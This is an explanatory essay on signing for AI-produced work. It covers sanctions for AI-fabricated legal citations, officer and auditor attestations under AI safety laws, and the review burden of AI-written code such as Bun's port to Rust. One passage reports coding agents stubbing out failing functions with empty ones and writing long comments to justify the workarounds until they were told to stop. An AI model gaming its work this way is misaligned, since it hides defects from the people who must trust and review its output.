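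The *Flycatcher* judge believed she could act on her own initiative only if she found bad faith. She found it because the lawyer either knew his citations were bad or avoided finding out, and because he was aware that his way of using AI would very probably produce bad ones. This reasoning, which is close to the doctrine of wilful blindness, applied to him partly because he filed two more papers with false citations after the judge had questioned the first. A lawyer who sincerely trusts a chatbot once might still avoid a finding of bad faith.

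Lighter outcomes are common. Only 116 of the 587 American entries record a professional sanction, such as a suspension or a referral to the bar. In Canada, 77% of the proceedings examined in Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. Courts have often reduced the penalty for lawyers who admitted the mistake at once, so the heavier penalties are partly for the cover-up. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still won despite the invented cases "because they were right on the merits".

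### Whether the rising count means the penalties fail

The database has grown quickly.

| Date | Decisions worldwide | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| Around the end of 2025 | 712 | Stanford CIS |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Other counts have risen too. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of British cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Droit-inc reports 8 Canadian decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

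Rodriguez concludes that current sanctions have not deterred lawyers. Some judges agree, including one in Indiana who wrote in 2025 that earlier sanctions had evidently not worked. The title of a 2026 post from the think tank AEI describes stopping lawyers from citing such material as a ceaseless struggle.

The count cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many of those a lawyer checked. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 100,000 two years later. If fear of punishment cuts the share containing an invented case from 2% to 1%, the number of such briefs still rises from 200 to 1,000. AI use has certainly grown. In a 2025 survey cited by Rodriguez, 54% of lawyers at private American firms said they used generative AI at work for at least one purpose.

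Detection has also improved. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and Charlotin has built an automated checker. He counts decisions rather than filings, so the total also rises when judges who once ignored false citations start writing about them.

Many of the people in the database have no professional licence to lose. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and about 83% of the Canadian decisions. Suspending a lawyer is unlikely to deter a tenant who wrote his own defence with a free chatbot and has never heard of *Mata*.

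The figures for American lawyers alone are a better test. Vaquill counted 4 decisions in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026. The number rose about fifteenfold in 2025 and, at the current pace, will a little more than double in 2026. Growth could have slowed because penalties have begun to work, or because most lawyers who want to use AI already do.

Newer AI models still give lawyers false citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the early models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. If each citation independently has a 6.57% chance of being false, a brief that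 cites 30 cases and is filed unchecked has about an 87% chance of containing at least one false citation.

There appears to be no study comparing courts with heavy penalties to courts with light ones, or sampling filings at random before and after a well-publicised punishment. Someone could run the second kind now. Liu and colleagues tested an automated checker built on GPT-5 that caught 84.4% of the false citations they had planted in old briefs, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a person would have to check them. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) proposes making courts report their AI sanctions to a central office, which would produce a fuller count of sanctions but still not a rate.

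Small fines may not be enough to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and a lawyer needs five minutes to confirm each one, at $400 an hour. The check costs $1,000 of her time. If the penalty is the median $3,000, checking saves her money only if more than one in three unchecked briefs leads to a penalty. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for the check, so the temptation to skip it is stronger for one who works for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings. But a suspension or a finding of dishonesty could cost a lawyer far more than $3,000, and most lawyers presumably do not want to deceive a judge.

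Rodriguez wants to change the rule as well as the penalties. He would apply the same objective test whether a judge or an opponent raises the problem, remove the 21-day safe harbor for invented cases, and make it easier for the other side to recover its costs. Several states are making the attestation more specific. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and accounts of what courts decided are not fabricated, and that California's State Bar has proposed an express duty to verify citations. A lawyer is more likely to notice that she hasn't checked her cases if she has to sign a statement that they exist than if she signs only that she made "a reasonable inquiry."

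### Many items and little time

Stephan had about a minute for each case, and Cigna's doctors had 1.2 seconds. A lawyer has more time, but an AI tool can produce 60 citations in the time she once needed to find one. In each job, preparing a document had come to take much less work than examining it. Clerks prepared Stephan's affidavits, an algorithm picked out the claims for Cigna's doctors, and a language model wrote the lawyers' briefs.

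Most of the items were probably fine, or at least nobody complained about them. Homeowners who had stopped paying seldom fought the case, and patients paid their bills. Someone who signs a thousand documents without trouble learns that reading them makes no difference to her day. She can sincerely believe the process is reliable, though she has only seen that few people object.

The organisation also gains from speed. GMAC could foreclose with a small signing team, and Cigna paid its doctors for a hundred hours instead of the many thousands that reading 300,000 files would have taken. A doctor who opened each file would have fallen behind colleagues who didn't. Lawyers are a partial exception, since many work alone or in small firms and keep the time they save, so no employer had to push them to skip the checks.

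Stricter wording did not prevent any of this. Stephan's affidavit claimed personal knowledge, which is more than an American chief executive claims about the company's accounts. He lacked the time to check, and GMAC had no reason to give him more as long as judges accepted the affidavits. Limiting the number of items each person signed would have dealt with this more directly than a heavier penalty for perjury.

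### Errors that are cheap to find

Opposing lawyers miss invented citations, even though these are about the easiest false statements to expose. Anyone can search a database for the citation and find nothing, and opposing lawyers are paid to look for weaknesses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) recounts how, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court refused to make the offending side pay sanctions to its opponents, who had not alerted the court to the fabricated citations. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that judges increasingly criticise lawyers who fail to spot the other side's invented citations.

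A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one, because somebody has to read it. *Is this Citation on Point?* warns that tools which confirm only that a case exists will miss this error. As more lawyers use such tools, invented cases may decline while misread ones remain, so the count in the database could overstate how much briefs have improved.

Robo-signing stayed hidden longer because a false affidavit looks the same as a true one. It came out only when Cox asked the signer, under oath, what he did before he signed. The questioning took one afternoon, and judges in thousands of earlier cases could have asked the same things.

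Questions like these would also expose an engineer who signed for AI-designed software without studying it, but she may never face an opponent with a reason to ask them. A flaw can also take a long time to cause harm. The Hyatt Regency's walkways hung above the lobby for about a year before they fell, and a flaw in the software that runs a water plant might matter only when a pump fails during a flood.

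## What are named people asked to sign under AI laws and company policies?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer of each large AI developer to sign a yearly statement about its models. The governor vetoed it, and the AI safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted do not require an officer's certificate. Illinois has an outside auditor sign instead. Under privacy and cybersecurity rules, executives do sign statements that can cover AI, and one of those rules requires them to attest to their own knowledge.

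### The officer's statement in SB 1047

California's bill SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. An early version required a developer's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to sign a yearly certification of compliance "under penalty of perjury" and send it to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, objected to the bill in a letter that more than 100 start-ups signed. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes Y Combinator's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This overstated the risk, because perjury generally means swearing to something one knows to be false. An officer who sincerely certified a model and turned out to be wrong would not have committed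 perjury. Brookings lists the meaning of perjury among the points on which opponents misrepresented the bill.

The critics' worry was still reasonable, because the early bill asked for "reasonable assurance" about models whose behaviour surprises even the people who build them. If an engineer had emailed the officer about an odd test result a week before she signed, a prosecutor might argue that she knew about the problem. A cautious officer might refuse to sign, and the company might then find someone less cautious.

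The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it that August. Nathan Calvin explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and changed the certification to a "statement of compliance" addressed to the state's attorney general. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Calvin noted that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply to an officer who lied. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass.

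The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the officer signing the statement to assess the harms the model could cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The statement also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, which materials the officer had reviewed, what testing supported the conclusion, and how to contact any third parties the company had relied on.

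An American finance chief signs fixed wording, but SB 1047 would have required officers to describe their review, so one who had read only a four-page summary would have had to say so or lie. The attorney general could have compared companies' descriptions, and an officer who expected that might have read more. The requirement would also have exposed an attestation like the one at TSB, whose chief information officer vouched for his supplier based on a letter that the board never saw. But the bill set no minimum for the officer's review, and a company's lawyers could have made a cursory review sound impressive.

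The officer did not have to claim to understand how the model worked. The developer had up to 30 days after first releasing a model to submit the statement, so the signature could not delay a launch, although the assessment and safeguards had to come before release.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the limits were $20 million and $60 million. These penalties fell on the developer and applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill contained no separate penalty for the officer who signed, but it let the attorney general seek penalties from an auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules.

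A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether the developer's safety protocol was worse than those of developers with comparable models, so the standard could have fallen if the whole industry had cut back on testing.

### Laws without the officer

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group on the largest AI models. The California Legislature then passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model, but no officer has to certify the framework, the developer's compliance with it, or the reports.

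New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these laws with SB 1047 and with the law Illinois enacted in July 2026.

| | Statement signed by an officer | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
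|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | 10% of training compute cost | 30% of training compute cost |
| California SB 53 | No | No | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million | $3 million |

New York's original penalties were much higher, at $10 million and then $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment lowered them but also made false statements easier to punish. The original act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or misleading statements, according to the National Law Review. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. California and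 Illinois use the same test. The fault standard for companies is therefore close to carelessness, since a company that publishes a reassuring claim without looking into it may have acted in good faith but would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable.

The New York and Illinois laws require developers to name people. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement that gives its names, addresses and owners and lists three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving inquiries from the government. That contact could be a junior lawyer who has never seen a test result. The developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, but neither law requires any other document before a model can run. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services decides the form of the statement and may require more information, so it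 could perhaps ask for an officer's signature later.

Whistleblower rules in California and Illinois do more to keep executives informed. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and at least once a quarter it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. An officer who receives a report of a failed safety test does not have to sign anything, but she would find it hard to claim later that she had not been told.

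### The auditor signs instead

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on their safety frameworks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the lead auditor signs the report to certify its results. The law requires no other signature on the developer's safety work.

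The auditor must describe any material departures from the rules, the method of the audit and the kind of information examined. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them real power. The act does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper (2026) points out, so early auditors will strongly influence what the term means.

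Sarbanes-Oxley requires both an outside review of a company's controls and signed certifications from its CEO and CFO. For AI developers, Illinois has adopted only the outside review. A good auditor should notice if a developer's safety chief has the title but no authority, but nobody at the company has signed a statement that the controls work.

An auditor who doesn't know why a model behaves as it does could still certify that the developer tested it exactly as the developer's framework required. This is the claim "I ran a sound process", except that an outsider makes it about the developer's process. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, which gives some protection against a purely clerical audit.

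The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before researchers changed the arrangement. Illinois bars the two from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. The developer can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or notes, which protects trade secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, whereas SB 1047 did.

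California signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813's scheme is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. According to a CalMatters summary of AB 1405, which may describe an earlier draft, people could report misconduct by registered auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors could sell covered audits. If the final law works this way, an auditor who signs carelessly could at least build up a record that clients and officials can find.

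The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on outside checks. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all familiar from Sarbanes-Oxley. But the executives only promised what their companies would do, and did not certify that the controls already exist. The accord is voluntary, so an executive whose company never built the controls would face no penalty under it.

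### Swearing to what you know

California's privacy regulator has gone further than the state legislature did on AI safety. Under regulations in force since January 2026, a business must assess the risks before it uses personal information in certain ways, such as to make significant decisions about people's jobs or loans with automated technology. An executive must then submit information about the assessments to the regulator and attest under penalty of perjury that it is true.

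The executive must be directly responsible for the company's compliance with these rules and know enough about the assessment to provide accurate information. The attestation includes a statement that she meets both conditions. A knowledge standard normally favours people who don't look, but an executive who attests that she knows enough about an assessment she has never opened cannot plead ignorance, because the false statement is about her own knowledge.

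Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The executive must know about the risk assessment, but she could meet that requirement without being able to explain why the system ranked one applicant above another. The assessment must describe the technology's logic and limitations, so she would learn something about how it works if she read it carefully. But if the supplier told the chain very little, the assessment may be vague, and she could still truthfully swear that she knows what it contains.

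Companies must make their first submissions by April 2028, so nobody can have been punished for a false one yet. Most of what they submit is basic information, such as the number of assessments they did, but the regulator can demand the full documents. California's wording makes a careless signature easier to punish, but someone still has to ask the executive what she read, as a lawyer asked Jeffrey Stephan about his foreclosure affidavits.

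### Certifying compliance, or admitting the gap

Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also run the RAISE Act's office, has required banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to report every year on their compliance with its cybersecurity rule. After an amendment in 2023, the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign to certify that the firm materially complied during the previous year. They must base this on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate it.

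A firm that did not comply can instead file an acknowledgement signed by the same two people. The acknowledgement identifies the requirements the firm missed, describes how far it fell short, and gives a timetable for fixing the problems.

Under most sign-off rules, a signatory with doubts can only refuse or sign anyway. This rule adds a third option that doesn't stop the business. If the security chief of a small insurer finds that 40 staff can still log in with only a password, she can report the accounts and promise to fix them by June. The acknowledgement may attract the department's attention, and an optimistic chief executive could use the word "materially" to argue that 40 accounts don't matter. Still, the firm has a lawful way to admit that it doesn't know enough or hasn't done enough. A similar option would be useful in a rule about AI systems that nobody fully understands.

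The two signatories claim that the firm met a list of requirements, such as testing its defences and controlling access to its data, and that they have the evidence. They do not claim to understand every computer system. One of them manages the work directly, so the chief executive is not relying only on certificates from subordinates.

The department has punished firms for false certifications. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million, partly because it had certified compliance without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which asks users for more than a password. In 2022 the vision insurer EyeMed Vision Care paid $4.5 million over security failures that also made its past certifications improper. In both cases the department investigated after intruders got into employees' email accounts, and it penalized the companies. Both cases came before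 the 2023 amendment, so they show little about how the department will treat the two people who now have to sign.

### The European declaration of conformity

The European Union's AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to draw up a declaration of conformity before selling it. The declaration states that the system meets the act's requirements. A named person must sign it, giving their job title and stating on whose behalf they are signing. Manufacturers have long drawn up similar declarations for toys and machinery.

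The declaration's wording is firmer than that of an American financial certificate, because it is not limited to what the signatory knows. But the company providing the system makes the claim, and it takes responsibility for the system by drawing up the declaration. The act aims its fines at providers and other organisations, and does not specify what the signatory must know or have read. For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved.

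A product manager could therefore sign for a recruitment system based on a colleague's completed checklist. The file behind the declaration must include detailed technical documents, and the authorities can ask for it, so somebody at the company has to know a good deal about the system, but the signatory may be somebody else. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so there is no enforcement record yet to show how seriously regulators will take the signature.

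### Who approves a release inside a company

Some AI developers have procedures that give identifiable people the decision on whether to release a model. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a report on what a new model could do and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the evidence was good enough to go ahead. Anthropic had appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The company has since rewritten the policy.

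Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviewed similar reports and made a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he had chosen, made the decision, and a board committee could review it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 allowed the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after the appropriate corporate governance body had judged the case for its safety adequate. It did not name the body or its members.

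These arrangements are closer to a sign-off regime than the state laws in one respect, because approval comes before release. The approvers can also refuse, which a lift inspector with an impatient owner may be unable to do in practice. But they do not attest to anything in public, and no outside authority can take away a licence if they approve carelessly. They work mainly from reports by their own staff. An executive with a scientific background can question a report on whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and can ask which tests the staff left out, but the policies do not say how much questioning is enough.

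SB 53 gives these procedures some legal force, since a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. If the framework requires the chief executive to review a safety report before each release, and he approves a model without opening the report, the company has arguably broken the law. The company, not the chief executive, would pay the fine, which is at most $1 million. The company could also remove this requirement from its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

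## Can anyone truthfully sign for a system that an AI designed?

A person can nearly always truthfully sign some statement about a system that an AI built, but that statement may cover much less than the public would assume. What she can claim depends on what she has had time to examine. The engineer who ran a software project in May 2026 published a detailed account of what he did before accepting the code, and it shows how small a share of the system that can be.

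### Eleven days to write, 33 weeks to read

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. He chose Rust because its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. About 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at a time under his supervision, and the job took 11 days. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

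We can estimate how long a person would take to read that much code from a study in which Cisco Systems recorded 2,500 code reviews by 50 developers over ten months. Reviewers who hurried found fewer defects, and AgileConnection's summary of the study, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, concludes that nobody should go faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour or continue for much more than an hour at a time. The company that analysed the data also sold the review tool, but it had no obvious reason to understate how fast people can read.

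Reading the old code at 400 lines an hour would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. At two one-hour sessions a day, the reading would take more than two and a half years. The change that Sumner accepted added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read at the same rate.

Even 400 lines an hour may be too fast. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports on an organisation where colleagues inspected code at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects. Developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14%, though people also tend to overlook their own mistakes. At 200 lines an hour, review would take 67 weeks instead of 33.

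The delay from having a person read the code is a bigger obstacle than the cost. The AI wrote the code in 11 days, but one person would need eight months to read it. At $100 an hour, those 1,340 hours of reading would cost $134,000, less than the roughly $165,000 that the AI work would have cost at Anthropic's prices.

### What Sumner checked

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which worked whatever language Bun was written in. There were about 60,000 of them, making over a million checks. He waited until every test passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that the tests were actually running.

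Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code for faults, seeing the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences between the old code and the new. He also read the guide that the agents followed and compared "a lot of the code" with the old version, though he does not say how much.

The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. A human reader would probably have missed some of them, because most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside an "assert" check in every version of a program. Rust leaves the similar-looking "debug_assert", and any code inside it, out of the version released to users. One of these checks contained a step that Bun's development server needed, so a feature that had worked in the developers' own builds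 broke for some users.

A careful reader might have caught another fault, because the agents had left a temporary number in the code, marked as a stand-in by a comment beside it. That number cut how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and the agents kept its structure, so people who knew the old code could find their way around the new code. Other signatories will lack these advantages when AI designs a system from scratch, because there will be no earlier version to know and perhaps no tests that predate the system.

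He also had an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026), an outsider, confirmed part of this account by finding the Rust version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

### Reviewers and the volume of AI code

Ordinary companies face a milder version of the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The engineers reached the target in April 2026. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The table shows how review changed.

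| Share of code changes that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures would miss faults that nobody has triggered yet and code that has become harder to maintain. The company had also set its target in merged changes, which reflected the faster output but not the reduced review.

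*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now make human inspection unnecessary. It cites research in which reviewers mostly discussed style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews do not find deep bugs. On this view, a firm loses little by dropping human review. But the same research found that review reliably spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues. Without it, the firm would lose one of the main ways people learn about code they did not write, and no test would detect that loss.

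Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*. The developers spent a median of about three hours a week on code review. In five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it and 23% expected to spend less. At three hours a week, reading Bun's old code would take more than eight years.

### Signing for the inner workings

Signing for a system's inner workings means claiming to understand how it works, so the signatory should be able to predict what the system will do in a situation that no test covered. Based on the figures above, one person can truthfully make this claim only for a fairly small system or after a long delay.

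Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, suggests a compromise in which an institution would identify the decisions that matter most, and someone would have to be able to explain the reasoning behind each one, endorse the outcome and answer challenges to it. In the control software for a water plant, these decisions might include when a valve closes, which sensor the software relies on and what it does if that sensor fails. The engineer might know thirty such decisions thoroughly and have only a general idea of the rest of the software.

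Ye was writing about academic peer review and journalism, and nobody has tested the idea on engineering. Its weak point is that the list will omit any important AI choice that nobody noticed, so even thorough questioning of the engineer will miss it.

### Signing for the specification and the evidence

A signatory can instead attest that a system meets a written specification, and cite the tests that support this. People who drink the water care about its quality, not the software's internal structure. A specification can also be far shorter than the system. If the water plant's requirements came to 4,000 lines, one person could read them in ten hours.

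Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to try, and 19 faults still got past Bun's million checks. A mathematical proof covers every case. AI can now write proofs that a small, well-understood program checks step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI or follow its argument. If the checker accepts a proof that the software meets its specification, an engineer has better grounds for signing than any number of tests could give her.

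She still has to know that the specification is right. Suppose it requires that a valve never open while the pressure is above a certain limit. Software that never opens the valve would satisfy this, and the proof would be correct. Somebody who knows the plant has to notice that the specification should also state when the valve must open. The proof also assumes that the sensor's readings are correct, so it doesn't rule out failures caused by a faulty sensor.

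### What readers of OpenAI's proofs still had to do

Mathematics is a good test of this kind of signature because a theorem is already a precise specification. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science. An internal AI model had produced the arguments, people had written them up with its help, and the model had then translated the results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 human assessments of the ten chapters.

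They found no surviving confirmed error of substance in any main result. But Lean confirms only the statement someone typed into it, and a reader has to judge whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper. Whether the theorem is as new or important as the announcement implied is a separate question. Reviewers of the fifth chapter, for instance, thought the mathematics very probably correct but wanted OpenAI to distinguish its new constructions more clearly from established methods.

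Human reviewers made mistakes too. An early audit of the sixth chapter reported that a condition was reversed. The reviewers had read text that software extracted from the PDF, and the software had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

One reviewer of the eighth chapter asked for minor changes, while the other said that the written argument was too compressed to verify completely. Yet OpenAI's files list finished formal proofs for all ten main results, so a mathematician might have good reason to believe the theorem without being able to follow why it is true. If a city accepted that standard for its water plant, the software could be very reliable even though nobody understood it.

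The audit is not fully independent, because Sienicki and Sienicki contributed to the assessments, and they disclose that AI helped them write the article. They do not claim that anyone has reconstructed all ten proofs. They state how deeply each chapter was checked and which parts remain uncertain, which makes their statement a fair model for a signatory.

### Signing for the process

A signature can cover the process that produced the system. Sumner could have signed a fairly specific statement about that process, because he spent much of the 11 days supervising it. When the agents made the same mistake repeatedly, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point they replaced functions that failed to compile with empty ones and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify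 it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The advantage is that one correction can prevent hundreds of errors, and an outsider can check whether the steps took place. The claim is weaker if the steps share a blind spot. One developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues doubted that AI could both write and review code, because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Sumner's reviewers caught serious faults, which suggests that it helps to use a fresh copy that lacks the writer's reasoning, but they also let through the number marked as a stand-in.

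A process can also weaken while its description stays the same. A manager at the company that He and colleagues studied could have certified in both years that the firm reviewed its code, even though people gave the code much less attention in the second year. An attestation about process therefore needs figures, such as the share of changes that a person examined and how long those reviews took.

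### Dividing the signature, and the 737 MAX

Ten engineers could each read a tenth of Bun's old code in about 134 hours, or a little over three weeks. Each could then sign truthfully for a part, as engineers already do when they seal only the structural or electrical drawings of a building. But systems often fail where the parts meet, as the walkways did at the Hyatt Regency.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen even in a heavily regulated industry. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and set further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf.

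During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful than first planned but left it dependent on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in pieces, through groups that were not in contact with one another, and that nobody at the agency had assessed it as a complete function. Divided approval was only part of the cause. Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the system, though a jury acquitted the one who stood trial. Dividing approval makes deception easier because each official sees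 only part of the system.

When several people split the sign-off, one more person therefore has to sign for how the parts interact and hear about every change that affects more than one of them. This may be a huge job. Sumner wanted to split the new Bun into about 100 units, which could interact in 4,950 pairs. Most pairs never do, but somebody has to establish which ones matter. In the busiest hour of the port, the agents recorded 695 changes, so a person could follow only those that altered the connections between units. AI developers could make this easier by keeping the connections few and simple, though that would make the system somewhat slower or less efficient.

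### Rules that already ask for human understanding

Some software projects have begun to set conditions on AI-assisted work. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must include a "Signed-off-by" line with every change. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding this line. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure that it meets the licence terms, add the line personally and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate line names the AI model that helped.

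The sign-off certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It does not cover how the code works. The duty to review comes from the surrounding policy. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy followed a meeting of maintainers in 2025. The developer who offered to write it down did not commit to enforcing it.

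LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, comes closer to requiring understanding. Contributors have to read AI-generated material themselves before asking anyone to review it, and should be able to answer questions about it. A maintainer who suspects that a contributor hasn't understood a change can ask about it without proving that AI was involved. Ye makes a similar argument about academic reviewing, where a conference used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke its ban on AI. Detecting that someone used a tool does not show whether they could defend what they submitted.

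Press reports in 2026 described an Amazon rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues. Their experience should help them notice errors, but their time is limited. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an active developer proposed about 44 changes a month by April 2026, and the median change was 61 lines long. A senior engineer responsible for eight such developers would receive over 21,000 lines a month, which would take about 54 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. The real figure would probably be higher, because a few very long changes raise the average above the median.

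Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules has changed what people know about the code they submit. The Linux and LLVM rules have one advantage over most laws, because the people who ask the questions will have to maintain the code and so have a reason to care about the answers.

### What a stricter rule could require

A law could make the signatory take part from the start. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude before any code existed, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He learned about the main choices while he could still change them. This approach takes the signatory's time throughout the project and makes the AI wait for her at each important choice. It also gives her a stake in the design, so somebody else should test whether she has judged it fairly.

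An examiner could question the signatory, without the AI present, before the system goes into use. North Carolina already has a similar rule, which requires engineers to be able to reproduce results unaided. Preparing to explain a system may also reveal faults in it. In the Cisco study, reviewers found hardly any defects in code that its programmers had annotated before the review. The analysts checked 300 of these reviews and concluded that the programmers had caught their own errors while explaining the code. But an examiner has to know enough to recognise a wrong answer, and people with that knowledge are scarce and expensive. A signatory could also memorise answers that the AI wrote, so the examiner would need to vary the questions, for example by asking what happens if a sensor reads zero.

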